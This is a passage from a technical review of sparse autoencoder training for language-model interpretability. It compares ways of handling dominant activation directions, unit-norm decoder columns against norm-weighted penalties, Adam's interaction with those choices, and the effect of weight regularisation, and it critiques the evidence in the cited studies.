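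Dropping high-norm tokens is simpler. Deng and colleagues (2026) did this when they trained *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, though they don't specify the cutoff, as Delisle and Tan note. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on six of these SAEs, and the choice mattered only at some layers. At layers 7 and 18, every cutoff removed the same 0.8% of tokens, and the ratio of content FVU to total FVU fell from 92–220 to about 1.03. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removed nothing and the ratio stayed near 4.

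The table shows how the filtered SAEs perform on the tokens left out of their training. On GPT-2, their error outside PC1 was 77 times that of always outputting the mean. Putting their reconstructions back into the model raised its loss to 5.32, against 4.11 with the standard SAE. On tokens below the cutoff, the filtered SAEs did slightly better than the standard ones for three of the models, but worse for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.343 against 0.278). Filtering is therefore workable if users apply the same cutoff and leave the activations of tokens above it unchanged.

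Lieberum and colleagues also filter tokens, but they exclude beginning-of-text tokens by identity instead of by norm. This works well at most of the Gemma Scope layers that Delisle and Tan audited, where the content-to-total ratio is about 1.05, but at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B the ratio is 1.56. For Gemma Scope 2 the median ratio is 2.1, so its published errors understate the error outside PC1 by about half.

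### Whitening

PCA whitening gives every direction a variance of 1. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each resulting coordinate by its standard deviation. In a model with n = 768, this reduces PC1's share of the variance from nearly all of it to 1/768.

Whitening was standard in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) applied it to SAEs in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They compute the sparsity penalty on whitened activations but undo the whitening before computing the squared error, so high-variance directions still count for more in their loss. Their theoretical case rests on a simulation with two dimensions and two features, in which the sparsest dictionary differed from the true one before whitening and nearly matched it afterwards. This is suggestive at best, because a real SAE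 has thousands of dimensions and more features than dimensions.

Their experiments trained SAEs of two widths on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. They scored the SAEs on the SAEBench benchmark suite. Sparse probing measures how well the best single feature predicts a labelled concept. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features can remove a confound such as gender from a profession classifier. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting one class's features harms only that class's classifier. Higher scores are better in every row.

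| SAEBench measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Sarawatula and Klindt emphasise that whitening improves ReLU SAEs by 54% on spurious correlation removal and 372% on targeted perturbation. Both gains start from a low base, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still score below unwhitened TopK SAEs. The ReLU comparison also may not be at equal sparsity, because they used the same three penalty coefficients with and without whitening, and whitening changes the scale of the feature activations. With TopK, which fixes L0, only the gain in sparse probing is statistically significant.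 That gain of 5.5 percentage points is the most convincing result in the paper, but it comes with a loss of about 4 points of explained variance.

Delisle and Tan found a similar tradeoff on Qwen-2.5-7B, where whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value. After whitening, a small error along PC1 counts no more than a small error in any other direction, but undoing the whitening multiplies it by PC1's very large standard deviation. On the other three models, whitening changed the error outside PC1 by less than 2%.

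The large gain on Qwen may come mostly from shrinking PC1 rather than from decorrelation. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, the transformation adds a constant equal to 10⁻⁴ of PC1's variance to each variance before taking the square root. In this model, the average direction outside PC1 has only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of PC1's variance, so the constant is about 300 times larger. The transformation therefore divides most directions by nearly the same number and mainly shrinks PC1. That would make it a soft version of removing PC1, which gave almost the same improvement.

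### Scoring features by direction

A standard encoder scores feature i by the inner product of w_i and the token's activation x, which equals ‖w_i‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w_i). A larger ‖x‖ therefore raises the score of every feature whose cosine with x is positive. Under BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature activations across the whole batch, high-norm tokens also get more active features, leaving fewer for low-norm tokens.

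Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong score for most current language models. These models apply RMSNorm, which divides each token's activation by its root mean square, before each sublayer reads it. The sublayer sees the direction and hardly any of the length. When they swapped directions between random pairs of tokens, the model's output distribution changed 219 times as much as when they swapped norms. Their replacement score is

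s_i(x) = e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w_i) + b_i

where x is the activation minus the decoder bias, b_i is the encoder bias and training sets a and b. With a = 0 the score ignores length, and with a = 1 it is an ordinary inner product with a unit-length encoder row. In their preferred version, each feature has its own b and its own a, written as a shared value plus an offset. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they leave the reconstruction target at full length, so long tokens keep their weight in the loss.

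On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and 500 million tokens, the standard and cosine SAEs both explained 77% of the variance, but sparse probing accuracy was 0.813 with the cosine SAE and 0.667 with the standard one. Language-model judges rated about a fifth of the features interpretable in both SAEs. Training could have returned a to 1, but a shared exponent settled at 0.26 and no individual feature's exponent went above 0.5. The gain in probing accuracy shrank to 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and the standard SAE did better on sentiment. The advantage disappeared at deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates as well as rescaling them.

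These ablations are some of the few published tests of norm constraints inside an SAE. The rows below come from layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, and only rows with the same number of training tokens are comparable.

| Variant | Training tokens | Variance explained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cosine score, no learned scale | 5M | 0.009 | 97% |
| One learned scale, a fixed at 0 | 5M | 0.449 | 76% |
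| Length restored after decoding, decoder columns free | 5M | 0.550 | 0% |
| Length restored, encoder rows and decoder columns free | 5M | 0.554 | 0% |
| Length not restored, decoder columns free | 5M | 0.082 | 88.5% |
| Shared a and b, encoder rows free | 50M | 0.614 | 93.2% |
| Separate b for each feature, encoder rows free | 50M | 0.770 | 0.4% |
| Separate a for each feature, no shared part | 50M | 0.721 | 83.4% |

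A pure cosine score fails because it cannot exceed 1 and the decoder's columns have unit length, while activations at this layer have a norm of about 407. The missing magnitude can come from the learned exponent or from a final step that rescales the reconstruction to the norm of the input.

The constraint on encoder rows is more delicate. Naihin and Stambler argue that if the rows are free, those that grow take up more of the BatchTopK selection, and features with shorter rows stop receiving gradient. A separate scale for each feature can compensate for the drift in row norms. The decoder constraint made almost no difference once they restored the length. But all of these SAEs use BatchTopK without an L1 penalty, so the result doesn't address the L1 loophole that first motivated unit-length decoder columns.

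The starting scale also matters. The scale e^b is initialised at √n, which is 64 for Qwen3-8B. With this initialisation, every feature died at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where activations have a norm of only 6.3. Starting from the mean activation norm instead fixed this.

One of their diagnostics is hard to accept as reported. They say the standard SAE explains 77% of the variance overall, but that its reconstructions are 9.5 times as long as the inputs on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Errors that large on those tokens would add far more squared error than the total variance of the dataset. They attribute the contrast to the small variance within that quarter, but this does not reconcile the two figures, which were probably measured on different sets of tokens.

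### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call a bypass, is to remove PC1 from the SAE's input. They compute PC1 from 50,000 centred activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on the remainder. At inference they add the component and the mean back to the SAE's output.

Methods that remove the first principal component (PC1) from activations have to add it back because the language model depends on it. Fixing every token's PC1 coefficient at the average raised the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44.

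With the bypass, top-50 sharing rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models whose important features had failed to recur. The FVU outside PC1 fell in every model tested, by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% on the others. Qwen gains most because its standard SAE uses about 27 of its 64 active features on PC1 even for ordinary tokens, compared with 3 on GPT-2. Substituting the SAE's output into Qwen-2.5-7B also increased the model's loss by 44% less. The bypass carries one extra number per token, but with k reduced to 63 to compensate, it kept 99% of the improvement on Qwen and 68–80% on three other models.

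Most of the dictionary is no more reproducible than before. Across all features, sharing on GPT-2 fell from 46.6% to 44.3%. The top features became easier for a language model to describe on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but harder on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The method also worked on crosscoders in a small test.

One suggestion for an existing SAE is to exclude features from the importance ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of live features and gives top-50 sharing of 77.5% to 96% without retraining. On GPT-2, ignoring only the first token when computing importance raised sharing from 5.5% to 70%.

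### Where the studies disagree

Naihin and Stambler conclude that most of a standard SAE's features detect activation norm. They could match only 8,661 features between their standard and cosine SAEs, and the other 55,789 standard features did 86% of their firing on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. Delisle and Tan estimate that only about 1% of features are affected. Some of this gap comes from different definitions, since a feature can fire mostly on high-norm tokens without pointing along PC1. Such a feature may also represent something else that high-norm tokens have in common, so the evidence doesn't show that all 55,789 detect norm.

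The sparse probing results conflict more directly. Whitening improved sparse probing by about 5 points and cosine scoring improved it by up to 15, but the PC1 bypass changed single-feature accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points across eight models. If the dominant direction made standard features poor probes, removing it should have helped. The probing gains more likely come from correcting for ordinary differences in length or for unequal variances in the remaining directions. Delisle and Tan did not test cosine scoring, so a comparison on the same activations is still missing.

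The case for per-token normalisation also looks weaker now. Its stated purpose is to equalise the influence of tokens on the loss, but when Naihin and Stambler reweighted the standard loss to equalise gradients across token lengths, they recovered only 2% to 7% of the probing gain.

The experiments in all three papers are modest in scale. Sarawatula and Klindt tested a single middle layer in each of two small models. Naihin and Stambler tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, but ran most of their ablations on 5 to 50 million tokens. Delisle and Tan included a 70-billion-parameter model, but trained on 5 million distinct tokens with dictionaries of at most 32,768 features.

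Their short texts matter more than the small dictionaries. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at 128 tokens, and texts in one of their samples averaged about 77, so first tokens were much more common than in typical SAE training data. If only the first token is massive, as is nearly the case in GPT-2, moving to 2,048-token texts makes massive tokens 27 times rarer. PC1's share in GPT-2 would then fall from 97% to roughly 52%, and the factor by which error is understated would fall from 30 to 2. They measured this kind of drop on a released Pythia-160M SAE, where PC1's share went from 88% with 128-token texts to 33% with 2,049-token texts.

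### Choosing a treatment

The most useful measurement before training is PC1's share of the variance, computed with and without the first token on texts as long as those in the training data. Delisle and Tan report these shares for texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning-of-text token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
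| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

If PC1 holds a small share of the variance, a single constant is probably enough. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, PC1 holds 11%, top-50 sharing is already 96%, and the bypass does not improve it.

If the share falls sharply without the first token, as in GPT-2, dropping that token from training and evaluation removes most of the problem. On tokens below the norm cutoff, GPT-2 SAEs trained without high-norm tokens were as accurate as those with PC1 removed. But as the two Llama rows show, dropping the first token no longer helps when the special token at the start is missing, because massive activations then appear at other positions. In Gemma-2-2B, the share falls to 15% only after dropping all special tokens. The measurement has to use the same tokenisation as the training run.

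If PC1 dominates either way, as in Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Pythia models, the bypass has the best supporting evidence. For TopK SAEs, a small L1 penalty on the feature activations is an alternative when the main concern is which features rank as important. Whitening or cosine scoring is more suitable for finding single features that match known concepts, though cosine scoring is best limited to models that use RMSNorm. Under any of these treatments, reporting w₁ and the FVU outside PC1 alongside the total requires only one extra projection. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a total FVU of 0.0004 comes with an FVU as high as 0.33 outside PC1.

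## Choosing between unit-norm decoder columns and a norm-weighted penalty

An SAE can lower its L1 penalty by lengthening its decoder columns, even when the inputs are scaled or filtered. Holding every column at length 1 prevents this, as does weighting the penalty by column length. Both methods have the same lowest attainable loss, so any difference between the resulting SAEs must come from how training proceeds.

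### Holding every column at length 1

An ordinary optimiser step changes the length of a column. To keep the columns at unit length, as Bricken and colleagues did, implementations add two operations to each training step. Costa and Tolooshams describe the usual sequence, which for each column d_i is:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to d_i.
2. Remove the part of the gradient parallel to the column: g_i ← g_i − (g_i · d_i) d_i.
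3. Take the Adam step with what remains.
4. Divide the column by its new length: d_i ← d_i / ‖d_i‖.

Step 4 keeps the columns at length 1 by itself, so step 2 may look redundant. With plain gradient descent it nearly is. Costa and Tolooshams expand the renormalised update in powers of the learning rate η and get

d_i⁺ = d_i − η (g_i − (g_i · d_i) d_i) + terms of order η²

To first order, renormalising already removes the parallel part, but this derivation assumes a plain gradient step. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients (roughly the last 10 steps at the usual settings) and of their squares (roughly the last 1,000), and divides the first by the square root of the second, one coordinate at a time. Renormalising the column does not remove the parallel part from those averages.

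The parallel part of the gradient doesn't fade during training, either. Suppose a single feature has to reconstruct a signal of size s. The L1 penalty holds its activation f at s − λ/2, so the gradient of the squared error along the column is −λf, which constantly pushes the column to grow longer. Step 4 undoes this growth after every update but doesn't reduce the gradient that causes it.

In a two-dimensional example, let the decoder column be (0.6, 0.8) and let p = (0.8, −0.6) be perpendicular to it. Suppose the gradient is −1 along the column and 0.1 along p, so the column should turn away from p to lower the loss. Adam's first step moves each coordinate by the learning rate η, and the gradient determines only the sign of each move.

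| Method | Gradient used | Step | Movement along p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no projection | (−0.52, −0.86) | η (0.52, 0.86) | −0.1η |
| Gradient descent, with projection | (0.08, −0.06) | η (−0.08, 0.06) | −0.1η |
| Adam, no projection | (−0.52, −0.86) | η (1, 1) | +0.2η |
| Adam, with projection | (0.08, −0.06) | η (−1, 1) | −1.4η |

Without the projection, Adam turns the column in the wrong direction. Real gradients are noisy, and their component parallel to the column is rarely this dominant, so the effect in practice is probably much milder. According to Costa and Tolooshams, Bricken and colleagues found that projecting improved the training objective slightly but consistently. Gao and colleagues also project, as does Stevens, and both cite the interaction with Adam as the reason.

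The last row of the table also shows why projection cannot replace renormalisation. The projected gradient has no component along the column, but Adam's step has a component of 0.2η along it, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately and so changes the gradient's direction. Even an exactly perpendicular step of length δ stretches a unit column to √(1 + δ²). With n = 512 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a full-sized Adam step has δ ≈ 0.0011. A million such steps, the number in Bricken and colleagues' training run, would stretch a unit column to a length of about 1.5 and cut its L1 penalty by a third. These are upper estimates, because most Adam steps are smaller.

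The projection belongs between computing the gradient and the Adam step, because projecting Adam's output leaves the parallel part in Adam's running averages. If the training recipe clips gradients, the projection should also come before the clipping. For example, if the parallel part has norm 10 and the rest has norm 1, clipping to norm 1 first leaves only about 0.1 of useful gradient, whereas projecting first leaves all of it. Anyone who saves a moving average of the weights, as Gao and colleagues do, should renormalise it too, because the average of unit vectors in different directions is shorter than 1.

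Normalising along the wrong matrix axis is a worse mistake, and it produces no error message. Here, W_d has one column per feature, and PyTorch's linear layer stores a decoder the same way. Stevens's code normalises along the other axis because it stores one row per feature. Applied to a decoder with one column per feature, the same line would scale each of the n rows to length 1, so the matrix's squared entries would add up to n instead of m. With n = 512 and m = 4,096, a typical column would have length 0.35, and a single column could grow to 22.6 if others shrank. Training could then reduce the penalty on common features at the expense of rare ones, which reopens part of the loophole. Printing the minimum and maximum column lengths after a few steps is enough to catch this.

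The projection needs one inner product per feature, computed by multiplying the gradient and the decoder entry by entry and summing over the n coordinates. A similar mistake here is to use a matrix product, which would compute an inner product for every pair of features.

### Leaving the lengths free

In April 2024 Anthropic dropped the constraint and changed the loss to

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) ‖d_1‖ + … + f_m(x) ‖d_m‖)

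Each product f_i(x) ‖d_i‖ is the length of the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic suggests thinking of this product, rather than f_i(x), as the feature's activation. After training, it rescales the SAE so that the decoder columns have length 1.

The norm-weighted penalty needs neither projection nor renormalisation, so Adam can treat the decoder like any other matrix. With a single feature, the penalty adds a gradient of +λf along the column, which at the optimum exactly cancels the −λf from the squared error, leaving no net gradient on the column's length.

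The cancellation depends on letting gradients flow through ‖d_i‖. If the code treats the length as a constant when it computes the penalty, the −λf term is no longer cancelled, and the columns keep growing while the encoder rows shrink. The weighted penalty is still proportional to the length each feature adds to the reconstruction, so the activations stay sparse, but the weights never converge.

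### Why the best attainable loss is the same

Take an SAE with free column lengths and rescale one feature, dividing its encoder row and bias by a positive number c and multiplying its decoder column by c. The reconstruction stays the same, as with the plain L1 penalty, but now the feature's term in the penalty does too:

(f_i / c)(c ‖d_i‖) = f_i ‖d_i‖

The weighted loss therefore does not depend on c.

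The two methods therefore have the same lowest achievable loss. Every unit-norm SAE is also a free-length SAE, and the weighted penalty equals the L1 penalty when all the lengths are 1, so allowing other lengths can't raise the lowest achievable loss. Requiring unit norm doesn't raise it either, because rescaling each feature of a free-length SAE with c = 1/‖d_i‖ gives columns of length 1 without changing the loss. A column of length 0 can't be rescaled this way, but it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a unit-norm SAE can match it with a feature that never fires.

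λ therefore needs no conversion between the two methods. Each local minimum under the unit-norm rule corresponds to a family of equally good free-length SAEs, one for every choice of column lengths. This equivalence fails if another term in the loss, such as weight decay, depends on the lengths of the weights. Anthropic avoids this by not using weight decay.

### How Adam treats short and long columns

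Adam's steps have roughly the same absolute size regardless of the column's length, so a short column turns faster. With n = 768 and Anthropic's 2024 default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a full-sized step has length 0.0014. A step of this size perpendicular to the column turns a column of length 1 by 0.08 degrees and a column of length 0.1 by 0.8 degrees. Under the unit-norm rule, every column turns at the slower rate for the whole run. With free lengths, two features that started with different column lengths in effect have different learning rates, although the loss treats them alike.

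The gap would be larger under plain gradient descent. Costa and Tolooshams show that a gradient step turns a column by an amount proportional to η/‖d_i‖, so a column shortened to a tenth of its length would turn ten times as far for the same gradient. Shortening the column also makes the feature's activation, and therefore the gradient, ten times larger, so the column would turn about 100 times as far in total. Adam removes the second factor of ten by normalising the gradient.

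The difference should not last long in a run that starts with short columns. To reproduce a signal at full size, a feature needs an encoder row and a decoder column whose lengths multiply to roughly 1 or more. If both start at 0.1, a typical value in Anthropic's 2024 recipe, the product is 0.01 and both have to grow. Lengthening a column from 0.1 to 1 takes at least 650 Adam steps at the learning rate above, a tiny part of Anthropic's default run of 200,000. Those early steps may still matter disproportionately, because the features' directions have not yet settled.

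After that, the column lengths have no fixed target. The invariance of the weighted loss implies that

d_i · ∂L/∂d_i = w_i · ∂L/∂w_i + b_i ∂L/∂b_i

where b_i is the feature's encoder bias. Under gradient descent with very small steps, this makes ‖d_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² − b_i² constant, so the balance between encoder and decoder at the start persists to the end. Adam does not preserve this quantity exactly, and its sideways steps tend to lengthen the columns for the same reason that projection alone lets them drift. A free-length column therefore tends to turn more slowly as training goes on, even at a constant learning rate.

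Length can also affect whether features move apart or together. Costa and Tolooshams analyse two features that fire on the same token, with tied weights, no bias and no sparsity penalty. If the columns have unit length, a small gradient step always brings their directions closer to perpendicular, unless they already are or both features add the same vector. If the lengths are free, the result depends on N = ‖d_i‖² + ‖d_j‖². When both directions match the token equally well, with inner product z, one step changes the cosine ρ between them by

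−2η z² (1 − ρ)(N(1 + ρ) − 2)

For ρ = 0.2, this quantity is negative only if N is above 1.67, so the features separate only above that value. Two columns of length 0.1 have N = 0.02, so they turn towards each other instead. This happens because short columns under tied weights reconstruct only a small part of the token. The remaining error still points along the token and pulls both columns in that direction.

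This is a possible mechanism for the near-duplicate features that SAEs sometimes learn, but no experiment supports it. Costa and Tolooshams kept the decoder columns at unit norm in all their training runs. Anthropic's encoder and decoder are equal only at the start of training, so the formula describes its recipe for the first few steps at most.

### Neither method removes shrinkage

A single feature with activation f and decoder column d adds a vector of length u = f ‖d‖ to the reconstruction. With the weighted penalty, training minimises (s − u)² + λu, where s is the length that would give zero reconstruction error. The minimum is at u = s − λ/2, which is the same shrinkage as with unit-norm columns, as expected from the equivalence argument.

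The post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* attributes shrinkage to a conflict between the squared error, the L1 penalty and the unit-norm constraint, which is partly correct. With free columns and a plain L1 penalty, a longer column could make up for a smaller activation, which would remove shrinkage but also the pressure towards sparsity. Once the penalty includes the column length, freeing the columns does not reduce shrinkage. Anthropic still listed shrinkage as an area for improvement after it had freed its columns, which is consistent with the calculation.

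The post also predicts that shrinkage will be more evident on inputs with high norms. At a fixed λ, the formula suggests the opposite, because every active feature loses the same λ/2, so a larger signal loses a smaller share.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage across a whole SAE with a number γ, chosen so that x̂/γ fits x as closely as possible. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and an SAE whose reconstructions are half the size they should be has γ = 0.5. Because γ depends only on the reconstructions, it can be compared between SAEs with different norm rules. They argue that dividing all reconstructions by γ after training would not fully solve the problem, because the L1 penalty can also lead training to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot repair. Anthropic's suggestion of some post-training to correct shrinkage may have the same limit.

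Changing the shape of the penalty has a larger effect. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe adds λ_S tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖) to the loss for each feature, with a default λ_S of 20. The tanh is almost flat once the length the feature adds, f_i ‖d_i‖, exceeds about 1, so the penalty barely shrinks large activations. A signal of size 5 keeps nearly its full size, whereas an L1 penalty with λ = 5 would halve it. But keeping a feature active adds about 20 to the loss, and leaving it out adds s², so dropping any signal smaller than √20 ≈ 4.5 gives a lower loss. For one feature in isolation, the recipe therefore reduces shrinkage but makes the cut-off sharper. The tanh penalty includes the column length in the same way as the L1 penalty, and for the same reason.

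### The evidence from trained SAEs

Anthropic believes the weighted penalty was the most important change it made after *Towards Monosemanticity*, but it published no ablation to support this. The April 2024 recipe also scaled the inputs, started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised λ gradually from zero and dropped the resampling of dead features. With all these changes, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, whereas the 2023 setup often produced higher losses, many dead features or many near-duplicates when m was large. These results don't separate the effect of the weighted penalty from the effects of the other changes.

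An ablation would be unusually easy to interpret because the two methods have the same minimum loss at the same λ, whereas losses from different sparsity penalties are normally hard to compare. Training two SAEs from the same initial function on the same data, one with each method, would show which gets closer to that minimum. Anthropic generally favoured changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that left it roughly equal and simplified the setup. The weighted penalty could have met either criterion, so its adoption does not show how much it lowered the loss. Anthropic said it aimed to lower the loss but acknowledged that this isn't the ultimate objective, so even a clearly lower loss would not show whether the features were any better.

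Gao and colleagues published an ablation for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 features and k = 32. Renormalising the decoder after each step slightly improved the squared error, and they kept it in all their experiments. They regard normalisation as optional for TopK but necessary for L1 SAEs that don't use the weighted penalty. Since TopK has no sparsity penalty, the ablation doesn't test whether normalisation closes the loophole. It tests only how column length affects training and the choice of active features, and those effects were small. Naihin and Stambler similarly found that freeing the decoder made almost no difference in BatchTopK SAEs with restored lengths.

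Gao and colleagues' L1 baselines also provide some indirect evidence, because they used a different norm rule on each model. On GPT-2 small, they held the decoder columns at unit norm and resampled dead features four times. On GPT-4, they used the norm-weighted penalty and replaced resampling with a gradual increase in λ over the first 5% of training. On both models, TopK SAEs did less damage to the language model's predictions than L1 SAEs with the same squared error. Gao and colleagues are less confident in the GPT-4 runs, and the two models differ in many other ways, but the advantage of TopK does not seem to depend on which norm rule the baseline used.

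### Gated SAEs

The loss of a Gated SAE has three terms. The first is the squared error of the final reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on π_i, the positive part of the gate's output for feature i. The third is the squared error of another reconstruction, which uses π_i in place of the final activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compute the third term with a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate but sends no gradient to the decoder. They hold the decoder columns at unit length.

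Replacing the L1 term with λ (π_1 ‖d_1‖ + … + π_m ‖d_m‖) removes the need for the constraint, but it conflicts with the frozen copy. For a single feature near its optimum, the weighted penalty has a gradient of +λπ_i along the column. The third term would cancel this with a gradient of −λπ_i, but the freeze blocks it. The column then shrinks at every step while the gate grows to compensate, and this continues indefinitely.

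One repair is to unfreeze the decoder in the third term, so that the two gradients cancel. The other is to freeze the column lengths in the penalty too, so that neither gradient reaches the decoder. The Gated SAE team tried both and found them about equally good, and clearly better than freezing the decoder only in the third term.

The combination gave a marginally worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the original Gated loss, which also needed resampling of dead features. The developers, who reported this informally and without figures, thought it might be worth accepting for a simpler training loop. The comparison is still useful because both versions included the other improvements from Anthropic's recipe, including the encoder initialisation and the gradual increase in λ, and the weighted penalty had no advantage. This suggests that some of the gain Anthropic attributes to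 the new penalty came from the accompanying changes, at least if L1 and Gated SAEs respond alike.

### TopK selection and JumpReLU thresholds

If the decoder columns of a TopK SAE can have any length, TopK may not keep the features that add the longest vectors to the reconstruction, because it ranks features by encoder output alone. Suppose feature A has an output of 4 and a decoder column of length 0.5, and feature B has an output of 1.5 and a column of length 2. A would add a vector of length 2 and B a vector of length 3, but TopK with k = 1 keeps A. B then gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on that token, so training cannot directly correct the choice.

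Ranking features by f_i(x) ‖d_i‖ instead would stop rescaling a feature from changing the selection, and the SAE would compute exactly what a unit-norm TopK SAE computes. BatchTopK has the same problem and can be fixed the same way, except that the ranking runs over all the tokens in a batch. Renormalising the columns also fixes the problem without changing the selection rule, which may be partly why it helped in Gao and colleagues' ablation.

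Anthropic's 2025 JumpReLU recipe does not constrain the norms of the decoder columns and includes those norms in both of its penalties, so rescaling a feature together with its threshold leaves the entire loss unchanged.

Column length still affects the gradient window. In the recipe, the reconstruction error and the tanh penalty move a threshold only through tokens whose raw encoder output lies within a window of width 2 around it. The pre-activation penalty also moves the threshold, using every token on which the feature is inactive. Measured by what the feature adds to the reconstruction, the window has width 2‖d_i‖. The columns are about 0.58 long at the start of training, so the window covers 1.15 units. If one column grows to length 2, its window covers 4 units and, if the outputs are spread evenly, contains about three and a half times as many tokens. Setting the width to 2/‖d_i‖ or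 holding the columns at length 1 would give every feature the same window in those units.

For an L1 SAE, the choice can be made largely on convenience, and the weighted penalty needs less code and is harder to get wrong. With TopK or JumpReLU, unit-norm columns have a further advantage because they put rankings, thresholds and window widths in the units of the reconstruction.

### Adding a penalty on the weights

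A penalty on weight size is one of the terms that break the equivalence. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to see whether SAEs trained from different random seeds would agree more often. Their L2 version adds λ_w times the sum of all squared encoder and decoder weights.

The effect of the L2 weight penalty depends on the norm rule. If the lengths are free, training can shift length between a feature's encoder row and its decoder column without changing their product, which is the feature's overall gain. For a given gain, the penalty is smallest when the two lengths are equal, where it is 2λ_w ‖w_i‖ ‖d_i‖. If the columns have unit length, the decoder's share of the penalty is constant and only λ_w ‖w_i‖² varies. Doubling the gain therefore doubles the minimum penalty in the first case and quadruples the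 encoder's share in the second. Jedryszek and Crook note that the same λ_w can therefore behave differently under the two rules, and that with unit-norm columns the penalty acts only on the encoder.

When decoder column norms are unconstrained and the L1 penalty applies only to the activations, the weight penalty also limits how much the model can reduce the L1 term by lengthening columns and shrinking activations. Suppose a feature with a unit-length column has an average L1 penalty of 0.01, and λ_w is 10⁻⁵. Lengthening the column by a factor c reduces the L1 term to 0.01/c but raises the decoder term to 10⁻⁵c². Ignoring the encoder, the total is smallest at c ≈ 8. The column stops growing there, but the feature's L1 penalty has already fallen by about seven-eighths.

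Jedryszek and Crook first trained SAEs with 1,568 features and an L1 activation penalty on MNIST. They matched features one-to-one across three seeds, separately by encoder and by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if the two matchings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. They called a feature alive if its encoder row and decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.1, which doesn't measure whether the feature ever fires.

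| Decoder and initialisation | Weight penalty | Decoder match above 0.7 | Shared, among alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free columns, untied start | None | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Free columns, untied start | L1 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Free columns, untied start | L2 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Unit-norm columns, tied start | None | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Unit-norm columns, tied start | L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% |
| Unit-norm columns, tied start | L2 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

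The jump from 3.6% to 48.3% in decoder matches can't be attributed to the unit-norm rule alone. Jedryszek and Crook changed the norm rule and the initialisation together, and either could have made two SAEs agree more. The free-column SAEs also had a plain L1 penalty, which leaves the loophole open, so the table doesn't show how unit-norm columns compare with a norm-weighted penalty.

All their language-model experiments used unit-norm decoder columns and tied initialization. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, at four values of k from 40 to 320. With λ_w = 10⁻⁴, the proportion of alive features shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

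Much of that rise comes from a smaller denominator. At k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 features alive, while the unregularised SAE had all 16,384. The number of shared features roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), while the proportion rose more than tenfold.

The large number of dead features may result from how TopK and the weight penalty interact. A feature outside the top k gets no gradient from the main reconstruction error, so the penalty can shrink its encoder row. As the row shrinks, the feature's outputs fall further down the ranking. If the optimiser is Adam, a small λ_w does little to slow this once the running averages of earlier gradients have faded, because Adam rescales even a tiny steady gradient to a full-sized step. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, an encoder entry of 0.04 would reach zero in about 800 steps. BatchTopK SAEs did not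 show the same split between a well-aligned group of features and a large dead group, so the outcome depends on the selection rule as well as the penalty.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a feature's decoder column to the model's activations as it generated text and checking whether the text changed as the feature's description predicted. At k = 40, the success rate rose from 6.3% for the unregularised SAE to 13.0% for the regularised one. But the 13.0% covers only the 185 of 300 sampled features for which a language model could produce a valid description, while all 300 features from the unregularised SAE had one. If the other 115 features counted as failures, the rate would be 8%.

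Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by reducing the dictionary's size. At k = 40, the surviving columns were about as close to perpendicular as those of the unregularised SAE, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.042 against 0.043. An unregularised SAE with about 1,700 features would be the natural comparison, but they leave that experiment to future work.

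## Initialising weights, biases and thresholds

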